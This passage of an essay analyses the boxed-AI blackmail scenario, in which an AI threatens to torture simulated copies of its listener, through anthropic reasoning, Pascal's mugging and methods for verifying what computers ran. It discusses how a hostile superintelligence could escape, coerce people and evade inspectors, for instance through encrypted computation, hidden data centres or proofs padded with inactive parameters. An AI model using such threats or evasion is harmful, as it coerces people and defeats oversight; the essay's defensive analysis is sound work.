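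Elga thinks that would be a mistake, and argues from a variant in which the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes up learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. But Al knew beforehand that someone would wake up in this state, so waking gives him no evidence about the coin, and his credence in heads should still be 10%. He gets that result only if he originally split his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate, since 5% / (5% + 45%) = 10%.

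Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that this is circular, because a crucial step in the last of Elga's cases is justified only if one already assumes that Al is equally likely to be either person. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that having no reason to change a credence isn't a reason to keep it. Al doesn't know that what he sees and thinks on waking is unrelated to which person he is, so his credence in being Al could be a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1. That wouldn't necessarily reassure Armstrong's listener, who might give in out of caution if the range included near-certainty of being a copy.

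Weatherson also shows that counting duplicates can conflict with ordinary chances. Suppose Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures his prisoner on a six. On any other number, he releases the prisoner, makes two duplicates, and rolls again. On a six he tortures both duplicates, and otherwise he releases them, makes two more of each, and continues in the same way. A prisoner who thinks about the next roll puts the chance of torture at one in six. But if the process ends with three people, he has tortured two of them, and if it ends with seven, he has tortured four. However long it lasts, he tortures more than half, so a prisoner who counts people puts the chance above one half.

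Other philosophers are more sympathetic. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, David Builes notes that many have been attracted to the principle, and he answers some of the objections. When the number of duplicates is known and finite, dividing credence equally seems a reasonable default, since nothing favours one over another. But this does little to help Armstrong's AI, because Dr. Evil knows that a duplicate exists, whereas the boxed AI's listener has only the AI's word for it. Elga also limits the principle to people in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to extend it to different worlds, because you would then have to think you were as likely as not to be a brain in a vat.

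### From 0.1% to 99.9%

Let *c* be the listener's credence, before considering whether they might be a copy, that the AI is running *N* indistinguishable copies of them. Two well-known rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world give very different probabilities that the listener is a copy.

On the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, one starts with the ordinary probability of each possible world. One then reasons as if selected at random from the observers in that world who belong to some "reference class", as Armstrong's own *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) explains. If the class contains only the listener and the copies, the chance of being a copy is

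*cN* / (*N* + 1)

This can never exceed *c*, however many copies the AI says it is running.

On the self-indication assumption, or SIA, a world counts for more if it contains more people in one's situation. The world with copies gets a weight of *c*(*N* + 1) and the world without them a weight of 1 − *c*. The chance of being a copy is then

*cN* / (*cN* + 1)

If the listener thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the AI is running a million copies of them, their chance of being one of the copies is 0.1% under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and 99.9% under the self-indication assumption (SIA).

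The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both assumptions and defends a version of SSA, while the physicist Ken Olum has defended SIA. Their disagreement is closely related to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory between the two awakenings. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders", including Elga in an earlier paper, say one third. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) notes that SSA leads to the halfers' answer and SIA to the thirders'.

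SIA has the strange consequence that people who rely on it alone strongly prefer theories on which the universe is highly populated, because such a universe has more chances to contain them (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman 2026, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*). *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* reports an argument that thirders' methods, with some plausible extensions, would make someone certain that the universe is infinite without any observations.

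The trouble with SSA is choosing the reference class, which greatly affects the listener's probability of being a copy. If the class contains all eight billion people alive and any copies, a person selected at random has one chance in eight billion of being in the listener's exact situation when there are no copies, and about one in 8,000 when there are a million. Being in that situation is then a million times more probable if the copies exist, and SSA also gives a 99.9% chance of being a copy.

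The comforting answer of 0.1% therefore requires a reference class of people whose experiences are all identical, and such a class gives wrong answers in other cases. In one example, a coin toss decides whether researchers put a hundred people in green rooms, or one in a green room and 99 in blue rooms. Someone who wakes up in a green room should strongly suspect that all the rooms are green. With a reference class limited to people who see green, that person would still put the probability at 50%.

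Brewer and colleagues propose using a broad class and multiplying the chance that someone with exactly one's own memories exists by the chance of picking such a person at random from the class. They argue that any large enough class leads to the same substantive conclusions. They apply the method to life on other planets, but for Armstrong's case it would also give 99.9%.

### What the listener should do with the number

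Being 99.9% sure of being a copy is not enough reason to release the AI, because a copy's release button does nothing, while the original's could cause a disaster. If the copies are exact, they will all make the same choice, so the listener is in effect choosing for everyone. The choice is between letting the AI out and refusing, in which case it tortures *N* copies if they exist, which has probability *c*. In the example above, refusing leads to an average of 1,000 tortured copies.

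A listener who thinks each copy's suffering matters as much as anyone else's should therefore compare 1,000 cases of torture with the harm the AI would do once free. SIA leads to the same comparison because under it the listener is 1,000 times more likely to be a copy who will suffer for refusing than the original who could free the AI. A listener who cares only about how the copies and the original fare on average would compare a one-in-a-thousand risk of torture with the AI's release, as under SSA with the narrow class.

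*Anthropic decision theory* draws a similar connection between the reference class and the people Sleeping Beauty cares about. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that credences of this kind encode a person's practical goals, and that rationality never requires a particular credence. If so, the dispute between 0.1% and 99.9% is largely about whether torturing a million copies is a million times worse than torturing one. The closing question then mainly gives selfish listeners a reason to worry. It adds little to the opening threat for listeners who already care about the copies, assuming the copies would be conscious.

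Even the higher figure doesn't clearly justify giving in. Releasing a hostile superintelligence might kill eight billion people, and a listener could reasonably consider that worse than a thousand cases of torture. The AI could respond by claiming to run more copies, so it matters how credible large numbers are.

### Doubts about the copies

The simplest reply to the AI is that it can't prove it is running anything and could make the same claim if it weren't. This reply is good for anyone who reasons by SSA with the narrow class, since the danger can't exceed *c*. It is weaker for anyone who accepts SIA, because even a small *c* leaves a large danger if *N* is large enough.

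The AI might offer some evidence by printing a prediction of the listener's next few sentences and leaving it face down until the listener has spoken. An accurate prediction would suggest the AI had a detailed model of the listener. But predicting someone's words may not require a copy of the whole mind, and it doesn't require a million copies.

Another reply is that the AI lacks the data or the computing power. An AI that knows someone only through a text conversation has far too little information to reproduce that person's memories. Suppose also that running one copy at normal speed takes one processor. Replaying the conversation to a million copies in real time would take a million processors. Putting each copy through a thousand years of torture in one day would mean running it about 365,000 times faster, which would take about 365 billion processors.

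Elga's account of Dr. Evil suggests that even a simulated listener could trust their memory of how powerful the computer is. Dr. Evil's duplicate is wrong about who had the experiences he remembers, but his memories accurately record what happened to Dr. Evil. In the same way, an exact copy of the listener would correctly remember the size of the box. If the box is too small to run copies, both the original and any copy would have good reason to conclude that there are none.

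The AI could instead have invented the listener's memories, including memories of the hardware. The listener would then not be a copy of anyone, and the threat would depend on the more familiar sceptical hypothesis that nearly everything one believes about the world is false. Elga thinks it reasonable to give such hypotheses very little credence even if the evidence can't rule them out. His principle makes an exception only for people who are confident that someone else in their world has exactly the same experiences.

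These practical doubts protect the listener from a boxed AI better than they would protect a government from an escaped superintelligence. An escaped AI might control many data centres and have scanned the brains of captured officials. It could then release one of these officials and truthfully tell them that copies of them were facing the same decision.

### A policy of switching it off

Many readers of Armstrong's story say they would reset the AI at once. Being willing to do this can deter the threat. The more accurately the AI can simulate the listener, the better it can predict the reset, and if it expects a reset, it has no reason to make the threat or run the copies.

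A known policy of this kind also changes what the listener should infer from a threat. Suppose the listener starts with a 10% credence that the AI can copy them. An AI with that ability would know about the policy and might make the threat 1% of the time, perhaps by mistake. An AI without it might bluff half the time. The threat is then 50 times as likely from an AI that lacks the ability as from one that has it, so hearing it lowers the odds that the AI has the ability from 1 to 9 to 1 to 450, a credence of about 0.2%.

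The policy works only if the listener would follow it. A listener who promised to reset the AI but would lose their nerve on hearing the closing question would not deter it, because the AI can foresee that too. A listener who accepts SIA is especially likely to waver, since at that moment the danger seems to be 99.9%. Taking the decision away from the listener would be safer, for instance with a device that automatically resets the computer whenever the AI makes a threat.

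The policy also doesn't guarantee that there are no copies. An AI might run copies of the listener to find the most persuasive thing to say, whatever it finally said. Those copies could hear a threat that the original never hears, though the AI would have little to gain from torturing them afterwards.

The policy fails against an AI that makes and carries out its threats regardless of how the listener will respond. Suppose that without the policy, every capable captor would make a threat and the listener would always give in. With the policy, only captors that ignore it would make threats, and the listener would refuse them. If giving in does 1 unit of harm and a carried-out threat does 10, the policy is better on average only if fewer than one capable captor in ten would ignore it.

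A captor could commit itself to threatening everyone in order to make a policy of never giving in useless. Each side would then want to commit first and make sure the other knew, though it is unclear why either would bother to check the other's commitment. While the AI is boxed, the listener has a large advantage, because a reset stops the AI from torturing anyone in future, although it can't undo what the AI has already done. After a takeover, nobody can reset the AI, and the nearest equivalent is a policy of never giving in.

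Elga also suggests a stranger defence. Before the message arrived, Dr. Evil could have filled his base with hundreds of brains having the same experiences as him, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. With 100 such brains and a single duplicate in the Force's laboratory, he would have about a 98% chance (100/102) of being one of those brains, and surrender would be the more dangerous choice. The Force could then make thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could respond with millions of brains. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on such a "brain race".

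Some of Armstrong's readers have proposed a kinder version, in which the listener resolves to create copies of themselves once someone has built a safe superintelligence, and to reward the copies that refuse to release the boxed AI. Nobody could verify that promise either, and the AI with the most computing power would have the advantage.

### A stranger who threatens more people than there are atoms

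On SIA, the listener's danger depends only on *cN*. If the listener thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI is running copies, the danger is 0.1% for a million copies and 99.9% for a trillion. So an AI that almost nobody believes could compensate by claiming to run more copies, as long as the larger claim wasn't proportionally less believable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a similar problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number is far larger than that.

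Someone who wants to minimize expected deaths multiplies the number of victims by the probability that the threat is true. Even if that probability were one in 10¹⁰⁰, the expected deaths would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky's concern was that an enormous number can be easy to describe, so a reasoner who gives less credence to complicated claims will not reduce the probability nearly as fast as the number grows.

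Bostrom retold the story in 2009 with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous number of happy days of life. Since this mugger makes an offer instead of a threat, a policy of ignoring threats doesn't solve the problem.

### Making large claims less probable

The economist Robin Hanson suggested reducing the probability of the threat in proportion to the number of claimed victims. If a person's decision affects *N* people, only about one in *N* people can be in that position, so a listener should be very reluctant to believe they are in it. The penalty grows as fast as the claimed number, so naming a larger one no longer helps the mugger.

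Yudkowsky later objected that someone who applied Hanson's penalty could never be convinced that the victims exist, even while looking at them. If the mugger tore open the sky and showed his victims to the person he was threatening, that would be excellent evidence by any ordinary standard. But no human experience could have a likelihood ratio anywhere near 3↑↑↑↑3, because the chance of hallucinating is always far greater than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

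The penalty also depends on how one reasons about one's place in the world. It follows from SSA if the reference class includes the victims. It doesn't follow from SIA, which gives weight only to people in one's own situation, and the mugger's victims are not in it. The same is true of SSA with the narrow class. The three approaches treat Armstrong's AI and the mugger as follows:

| Way of reasoning | Chance of being a copy (*c* = 0.001, *N* = one million) | Lower credence if the mugger names more victims? |
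|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only people in one's own situation | 0.1% | No |
| SSA, counting everyone | 99.9% | Yes |
| SIA | 99.9% | No |

None of them protects against both threats. Counting everyone limits what the mugger can gain from large numbers, but makes a selfish listener almost certain of being in the AI's box.

Even where Hanson's penalty applies, it limits the threat without removing it. Suppose the reference class contains eight billion people besides the victims, and one would otherwise put the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in a trillion. The expected number of deaths then can't exceed 0.008, however many victims he claims. At $10 million a life, preventing that many deaths would still be worth $80,000, far more than the five dollars he is asking for.

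The mugger's large number is also a reason to distrust him. Unlike a truthful mugger, who has to name the number of people he can really kill, a liar can choose whatever number is most persuasive. Larger threats therefore attract more bluffers, as in the extended version of Selten's kidnapping game.

Even if everyone on Earth made false claims of this kind, that wouldn't settle the matter either, because a true claim among them would still deserve a credence of about one in eight billion, which is enormous compared with one in 3↑↑↑↑3.

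Paying could also cause a disaster, for example by provoking a rival power that hates muggers, but this possibility offsets the threat only if the two risks cancel almost exactly. If the harm is large enough, the slightest difference in probability between the two disasters will outweigh everything else.

### Limiting the stakes or ignoring small chances

One can also reject the assumption that twice as many victims is always twice as bad. If utility is bounded, there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, so the expected loss can't grow without end. But this justifies refusing the mugger only if one already finds the threat very hard to believe. If the limit is equivalent to a trillion deaths, a credence of one in 10³⁰ makes the expected loss worth far less than five dollars, while a credence of one in a million makes it equivalent to a million deaths.

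A bound also has unpleasant effects near the limit. Someone who believed that a trillion people were already suffering would hardly care about saving another billion. How much those billion lives counted could depend on facts about distant planets unrelated to the choice.

Others would ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes altogether, an approach the philosopher Bradley Monton defended in 2019. Many people would treat the mugger in much the same way. But small risks can add up. If eight billion people each ignored a one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone, about 800 people would die. The approach also gives different results depending on how one describes the possibilities, since one can divide any likely disaster into many specific versions that are each improbable enough to ignore.

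Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that these difficulties are hard to escape. Suppose someone can either save ten people for certain or take a 99.9% chance of saving vastly more. Taking the chance seems reasonable. Now suppose they are offered the same kind of trade repeatedly, and each one cuts the remaining chance of success by 0.1% but vastly increases the number of people who would be saved. After about 6,900 trades, they have a one in a thousand chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and after twice as many, a one in a million chance.

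Someone who accepts every trade will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a huge one, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. Refusing a trade at some point means turning down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, which they call timidity. The remaining option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that the alternatives are so bad that tiny chances of sufficiently great value can plausibly outweigh certain, modest goods.

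These arguments leave the mugging without an agreed solution. But a counterparty dealing with a physical captor has an advantage over Yudkowsky's victim, because an AI that needs chips and electricity can't simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people. If running one person takes one processor, a captor with a hundred million processors can run at most a hundred million people at normal speed, and the counterparty can disregard any claim to hold more. The counterparty should still allow for hidden data centres and more efficient simulation methods than it knows of, but these are uncertainties about physical quantities, which it can investigate.

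## Proving what a computer has run

A counterparty that knows how much computing power a captor has still doesn't know how the captor is using it. A truthful captor would want to prove that it is running an emulation of a particular person. A counterparty that suspects a bluff, or has already paid the captor to stop, would want to verify that no such emulation is running.

Customers of AI companies want to know that they are getting the model they paid for, and governments that agreed to limit AI would want to check that a rival wasn't secretly training a forbidden system. In both cases, the owner of the computers has to prove what they ran without revealing their contents. Most people who work on this problem are thinking of uses like these rather than hostages, but a captor has the same problem, since it won't want to hand over its captives or its own code.

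### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea comes from computer science. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed using it to let a country prove that an object is a real nuclear warhead without revealing its design. The inspectors start with one warhead that they accept as real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. They then send neutrons through that warhead and through the object, with a bank of detectors behind each.

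Before the test, the host secretly loads both banks of detectors with starting counts chosen so that adding the neutron counts from a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The inspectors choose which bank goes behind which object. If both objects are real warheads, every detector ends on the same number, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A host with a fake can pass only by loading one bank to suit the fake, and half the time the inspectors will put that bank behind the real warhead, where the counts will come out uneven. A cheating host has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten such tests.

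A proof about a computer program also makes the prover fix its answer before the verifier makes a random choice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main steps for AI models:

1. The prover rewrites the program as a huge set of equations. It runs the program and records every intermediate value, because the equations have to hold for all of them.
2. It condenses these values into a short fingerprint, known as a commitment, and sends this to the verifier. If it later changes a value, the fingerprint will no longer match.
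3. The verifier sends random challenges. The prover can answer them correctly only if the values behind the fingerprint satisfy the equations.

Much of the third step is checking very long sums. Suppose the prover claims that about a trillion numbers (2⁴⁰) add up to a certain total. It labels each number with a 40-digit binary code and sends a short formula *g*. The values *g*(0) and *g*(1) should be the subtotals for codes that begin with 0 and 1, respectively. The verifier checks that the two add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number *r* and asks the prover to justify *g*(*r*), which is a claim about a sum half as long. After 40 rounds only one term is left, and the verifier checks it against the commitment.

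A prover that starts with a false total has to send a false formula at some point. Two different quadratic formulas agree at at most two values, so a false formula almost certainly gives the wrong answer at a random *r*. If the verifier picks each *r* from 2⁶⁴ numbers, the chance that a false total survives all 40 rounds is at most 80/2⁶⁴, or about four in a billion billion.

A valid proof is therefore close to conclusive evidence that a program with a particular fingerprint turned a given input into a given output. The prover can also derive the challenges from its own commitments, in a way it can't steer, and send the proof as a single message. This would suit a captor that wants to hide its location, and even an alien civilization light years away could check the proof.

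The weakest part of the proof is the commitment, a fingerprint of the computation's values, because it is secure only while nobody can find two sets of values with the same fingerprint. A superintelligence may be able to do this, even though human cryptographers think it is infeasible. If a government thinks there is a 1% chance that the captor has broken the scheme, the likelihood ratio in favor of the captor's claim can't exceed 100, however many proofs the captor sends. The government could reduce this risk by choosing the scheme itself or by demanding two proofs that rely on different mathematics. It should also refuse any scheme it can't examine.

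### The cost of proving one second

Proving a computation takes far longer than running it. Xia and colleagues measured the difference on a language model with seven billion parameters. Proving one layer's calculations took about 250 to 340 times as long as running them, and proving one step of additional training took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as running it. Checking a proof usually takes seconds.

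*Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, lists a system from a company called Attestable as the fastest. It can reportedly prove 53 tokens (fragments of words) per second for a model with 31 billion parameters, using one Nvidia H100 chip. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so this comes to 3.3 trillion operations per second on a chip capable of about 1,000 trillion. By that measure, the slowdown is again about 300-fold. noze adds that Attestable had not said by August 2026 what proof system it uses, so outsiders couldn't judge whether a dishonest prover could fool it.

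Nobody knows how much computing a brain emulation would need. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second to match what a brain can do. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 10¹⁶ as its central value, with a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but cautions that this is a unit of comparison, not an estimate of the computing needed to reproduce a mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a much wider range, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, because it is unclear how much biological detail a faithful emulation requires.

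The following table combines these figures with the measured slowdowns, for a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second:

| Operations per second of emulated life | Chips needed to run it at normal speed | Time for one chip to prove one second, at 300 times slower | At 10,000 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 5 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | 50 minutes | 28 hours |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 8 hours | 12 days |
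| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10 billion years | 300 billion years |

On the central estimate, a captor with 100,000 chips could prove about one second of a person's emulated life per second, even at the slower rate. On the highest estimate, it couldn't run an emulation or prove any part of one.

Whether a captor has enough computing power to prove what it has run depends more on how many people it claims to be running than on the size of a brain. If proving is 10,000 times slower than running, a captor that can run 10,000 people at normal speed could pause them all and use the same chips to prove one second of one person's life every second. A captor that says it is running a million people therefore can't claim that it lacks the computing power for a proof. Unless it has some other reason to refuse, its silence should count against it, as it does for Grossman's apple seller.

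The table counts only arithmetic, so it may overstate what the captor can do. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain's memory at about 10¹⁵ bytes, which would fill 12,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A proof needs even more memory, because the prover has to handle every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues cite a total of 2.9 terabytes for one training step of a seven-billion-parameter model, which fits on a single chip only because the software works through one layer at a time. An emulation is also harder to prove because it is one long computation in which each moment depends on the last. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives a similar reason why training is much harder to prove than a single answer.

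Sampling would reduce the computing time needed for a long proof. A captor could commit to the state of the emulation at every second of a day, and the counterparty could then pick 300 of the 86,400 seconds and ask for proof that each state led to the next. A captor that had faked 1% of the day would fail this check about 95% of the time. On the central estimate, one chip would need between 250 and 8,300 hours to produce the proofs.

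Faster methods exist, but they depend on less reliable assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a standard system takes 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method commits to a record of the run in 5.8 milliseconds and opens each sampled part of that record in a small fraction of a millisecond. This method works only if different models leave distinguishable traces, and a superintelligence could try to design a model for which this is false.

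### Chips that vouch for their software

A captor could avoid nearly all of this overhead by having its chips report what they are running, which is called attestation. The maker builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. When asked, it uses the key to sign a message containing that fingerprint, and the questioner checks the signature against the maker's records. The chip also keeps the program and its data encrypted, so that even its owner shouldn't be able to read or change them. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) puts the slowdown on recent Nvidia chips at no more than 7%.

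These features are already on sale, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Their security record is poor, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 weaknesses disclosed in Intel's and AMD's technology in 2024 alone. The chips are especially vulnerable to someone who can open and probe them. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a flaw that researchers created by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

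A superintelligence could keep the chips for as long as it liked. If a government thinks there is an even chance that the captor has extracted a key, an attestation has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. If the captor made the chips itself, it has all the keys, and an attestation is no better evidence than the captor's word.

Attestation, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, can guarantee that a program deletes its secrets after use. Schlegel and Sun discuss agents that use attestation chips to commit themselves to forgetting something. A captor might use such a chip to show that it had deleted a captive from one machine, but like a ransomware gang that promises to delete stolen data, it still couldn't prove that no copies remained elsewhere.

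### Inspecting the machine room

The remaining approach is to let inspectors in and measure the computers from outside. Baker and colleagues, led by researchers at the RAND Corporation, describe how rival states could check each other's AI projects. Cankaya's working paper, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system that inspectors could add to existing data centres. The system uses some of the same methods and requires neither side to trust the other's chips.

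First, guards and inspectors control who enters the building and what people touch inside. The inspectors put a device called a network tap on the cables that carry data in and out of each group of machines. The tap sends them only fingerprints of the traffic, so they learn nothing from it yet, but the owner can't rewrite the record afterwards. The owner keeps the original data and declares what each machine was doing.

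The inspectors then choose random fingerprints and ask for the data behind them. Separate computers inside the building repeat the declared calculation and compare the results. Cankaya's design uses at least three of these computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and no result leaves the building unless they agree. The chips have to reproduce the original calculation exactly, which is hard because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

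Repeating the declared work doesn't rule out undeclared work, so power meters provide a second check. If the chips use more electricity or time than the declared work should need, they may also have been doing something else.

In a third check, the inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data that the owner can't compress, then ask for the contents of random locations and time the answers. Reading a chip's own memory takes about 100 billionths of a second, while fetching the same data from another machine takes at least ten times as long. If all the answers are correct and prompt, the memory has no room left for anything else. Filling the main memory of a group of machines would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

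The memory check erases whatever was in memory before, including any hostages. A captor could refuse it on the grounds that it would kill them, and the counterparty couldn't tell whether this was an excuse.

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss these methods at a workshop on verifying AI development, hosted by the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Its report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), says that many of the methods are not ready for use at scale. Together with the other two proposals, it gives the following picture:

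| Method | What it relies on | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptography that the prover can't break | Work on language models, hundreds to thousands of times slower than running them |
| Attestation | An honest chip maker and chips that resist tampering | On sale, but with many known weaknesses and impractical for the largest models |
| Network taps | A tap on every link, and access to encryption keys | Stock exchanges use similar devices, but nobody has tested a full system against a hostile state |
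| Recomputed samples | Exact records and trusted computers | Prototypes |
| Power sensors | Knowing how much power honest work needs | Early experiments |
| Memory challenges | Knowing the memory's size, and very precise timing | Early experiments |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff who know what is going on | Available now |

Whistleblowers and interviews, in the last row, cannot help against a captor without human staff. They are two of the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues propose, and the two that governments could introduce most quickly. Espionage, a third layer, would lose its human informants but could still use satellites and intercepted signals.

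The proposals also differ in the opponents they expect. Baker and colleagues consider states determined to hide violations, but they look only for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. On the central estimate of the brain's computing needs, running one captive would take ten chips, or more if memory is the limit, so a system built to detect secret training of large AI models could miss hundreds of captives.

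Cankaya assumes a stronger opponent, a government working with all of its companies and the world's best hackers. But this opponent wants to stay hidden, and it will not cheat if its expected loss from being discovered is greater than its expected gain from cheating. A superintelligence that has openly threatened to torture people may have little to lose from being found out, and there may be nobody left who could punish it.

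The workshop report, which covers everything from commercial audits to agreements between hostile states, says that attestations from chips inside an enemy state's data centre would probably not be enough on their own, and that measurements from outside would be harder to manipulate. This applies even more strongly to a superintelligence. But all such measurements require the captor to admit inspectors, and a captor that fears a rescue won't do that willingly.

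### Everything the captor owns

A captor could prove that it ran one program with evidence from a single machine, but to prove that it ran nothing else, it would have to account for every machine it has. Baker and colleagues divide this task into checking known data centres for undeclared work and searching for undeclared data centres. The captor will use whichever kind of data centre is less likely to expose it, so the two checks together are about as good as the weaker one. If inspectors would detect 99% of secret simulations in known centres but only 5% of those elsewhere, a captor would run its captives elsewhere, and the inspectors would have a 5% chance of detecting them.

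When people hide data centres, the best way to find them is to track the chips. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle track each one from the factory until it is destroyed. If an AI had only partial control, a government might still have sales records to start from. But an AI with its own factories could make chips that appear in no human record.

Even in a data centre that inspectors know about, small measurement errors could hide many people. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so an emulation running on ten of them uses seven kilowatts. In a site that draws a gigawatt, a 1% error in power readings could hide ten megawatts, enough for about 1,400 emulations. Random sampling is more precise. In one of Cankaya's examples, 100 chips spend a day proving random samples of the work of 200,000 others. If every proof is valid, the inspectors can be 95% confident that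 less than 0.028% of the work broke the rules. If that meant 0.028% of the chips, a captor could still be using 56 of them, enough to run five people.

These margins may be acceptable for an arms agreement, where a small violation does little damage. They are much worse for a counterparty that cares about each captive. But they do limit the number of captives, so a captor that claimed to be hurting a million people at that site would be lying.

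### Simulations that an inspector cannot see

Encryption can prevent inspectors from telling what a machine is doing even when they have its data. Ordinary encryption protects data only while it is stored or moving, because a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Homomorphic encryption removes this restriction by scrambling numbers so that adding or multiplying the scrambled versions gives a scrambled version of the right answer. A machine can run a whole program this way without ever having the key.

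A captor could run an emulation in encrypted form at a data centre and keep the key somewhere else. An inspector would see the machine carry out an enormous number of operations on what looked like random numbers. For all the inspector could tell, those operations might be forecasting the weather. The captor could even encrypt the program along with the data, leaving only a general-purpose interpreter visible. Recomputing the work would give the same random-looking results, and the power meters would show only that the chips were busy.

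Secure multi-party computation, a related technique, splits data into shares held on several machines. The shares reveal nothing until someone combines them, so an inspector with full access to one site would learn nothing unless the other sites cooperated.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have run language models using both techniques, though significantly more slowly. A captor would need many more chips to hide a person this way than to run one openly, so inspectors could look for the extra computation. An agreement could also ban encrypted computation or require the captor to hand over the keys. Baker and colleagues note that network taps, similarly, are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key. Under such a rule, unexplained encrypted computation would count as a violation, though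 inspectors still couldn't tell whether it contained a person.

### When it ran, and what it was

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't show when a computation was run, so a captor could have run an emulation for an hour ten years ago, kept the proof and deleted the person. The counterparty can set the earliest possible date by supplying something unpredictable, such as a freshly drawn random number that the captor must read aloud to the emulation. Any proof that includes the number must describe a computation run after the draw. The latest possible date is when the proof arrives.

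Proof that a program has processed a newly sent number works like a video of a captive holding that day's newspaper, but it is harder to fake. A superintelligence can paste a newspaper into a video, but it can't prove that a given program processed a number the superintelligence hadn't yet received. Like the newspaper, the proof doesn't show what has happened since.

The proof also doesn't establish what the program was, because the counterparty sees only its fingerprint, an input and an output. Xia and colleagues describe an attack on proofs about language models in which the prover keeps a model's advertised size and structure but chooses parameters that make most of it do nothing. The proof is still valid because the model did produce the answer. Similarly, a captor could prove that it ran a program the size of a brain when a small script in it produced the screams and the rest did nothing.

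To rule this out, the counterparty would have to examine the program itself. A captor that allowed this would lose the secrecy that made zero-knowledge proofs attractive, and might in effect hand over a copy of its captive. Even with the full program, the counterparty would still have to determine separately whether the program is a person.

### The danger of asking for proof of harm

One reason not to ask a captor for a zero-knowledge proof of torture is that it may have to torture someone to produce one. The first step of such a proof is to run the program and record every intermediate value. If running the program hurts the person in it, and the cryptography is sound, the captor can't produce a valid proof without hurting someone, whereas it could fake a video of torture without hurting anyone.

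Suppose a captor has a stored scan of a person and falsely claims to be torturing that person. If the counterparty demands proof, the captor can make the claim true by running the scan and torturing the person. A captor with no scans could invent a simulated person and torture them. Demanding proof therefore gives any captor that hasn't hurt anyone yet a reason to start.

Checking a computation can add to the harm. According to Xia and colleagues, today's systems usually run a model in the ordinary way first and then recompute it in the special arithmetic that the proof requires, so one second of torture would happen twice. Recomputing a sample would be worse, because in Cankaya's arrangement at least three computers would repeat that second of torture, and the inspectors would be responsible for running some of those computers.

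A counterparty could ask the captor only to commit to the stored file and then prove that the same file, when run for a few calm seconds, answers a question that only the missing person could answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does something comparable for language models. The developer commits to the finished model once and can reuse that commitment in later audits, each of which needs only a short new calculation, without repeating the training. Similarly, the captor could show that it had a working file without replaying anything it had done to the person.

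Like a challenge question, such a test would be evidence that the hostages exist and of who they are, but not of how they have been treated. The counterparty may not need to know about past treatment to decide how to respond to a threat of future harm. It could also announce in advance that it will ignore any proof of harm, so that a captor would gain nothing by producing it.

Even the calm version could cause harm, because the captor might never have run the scan before the counterparty asks its question. If emulations are conscious, running the scan to answer would wake someone up as the captive of a hostile superintelligence, and the counterparty has no way to make sure that the captor stops the program afterward.

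## Whether a simulated captive is a person who suffers

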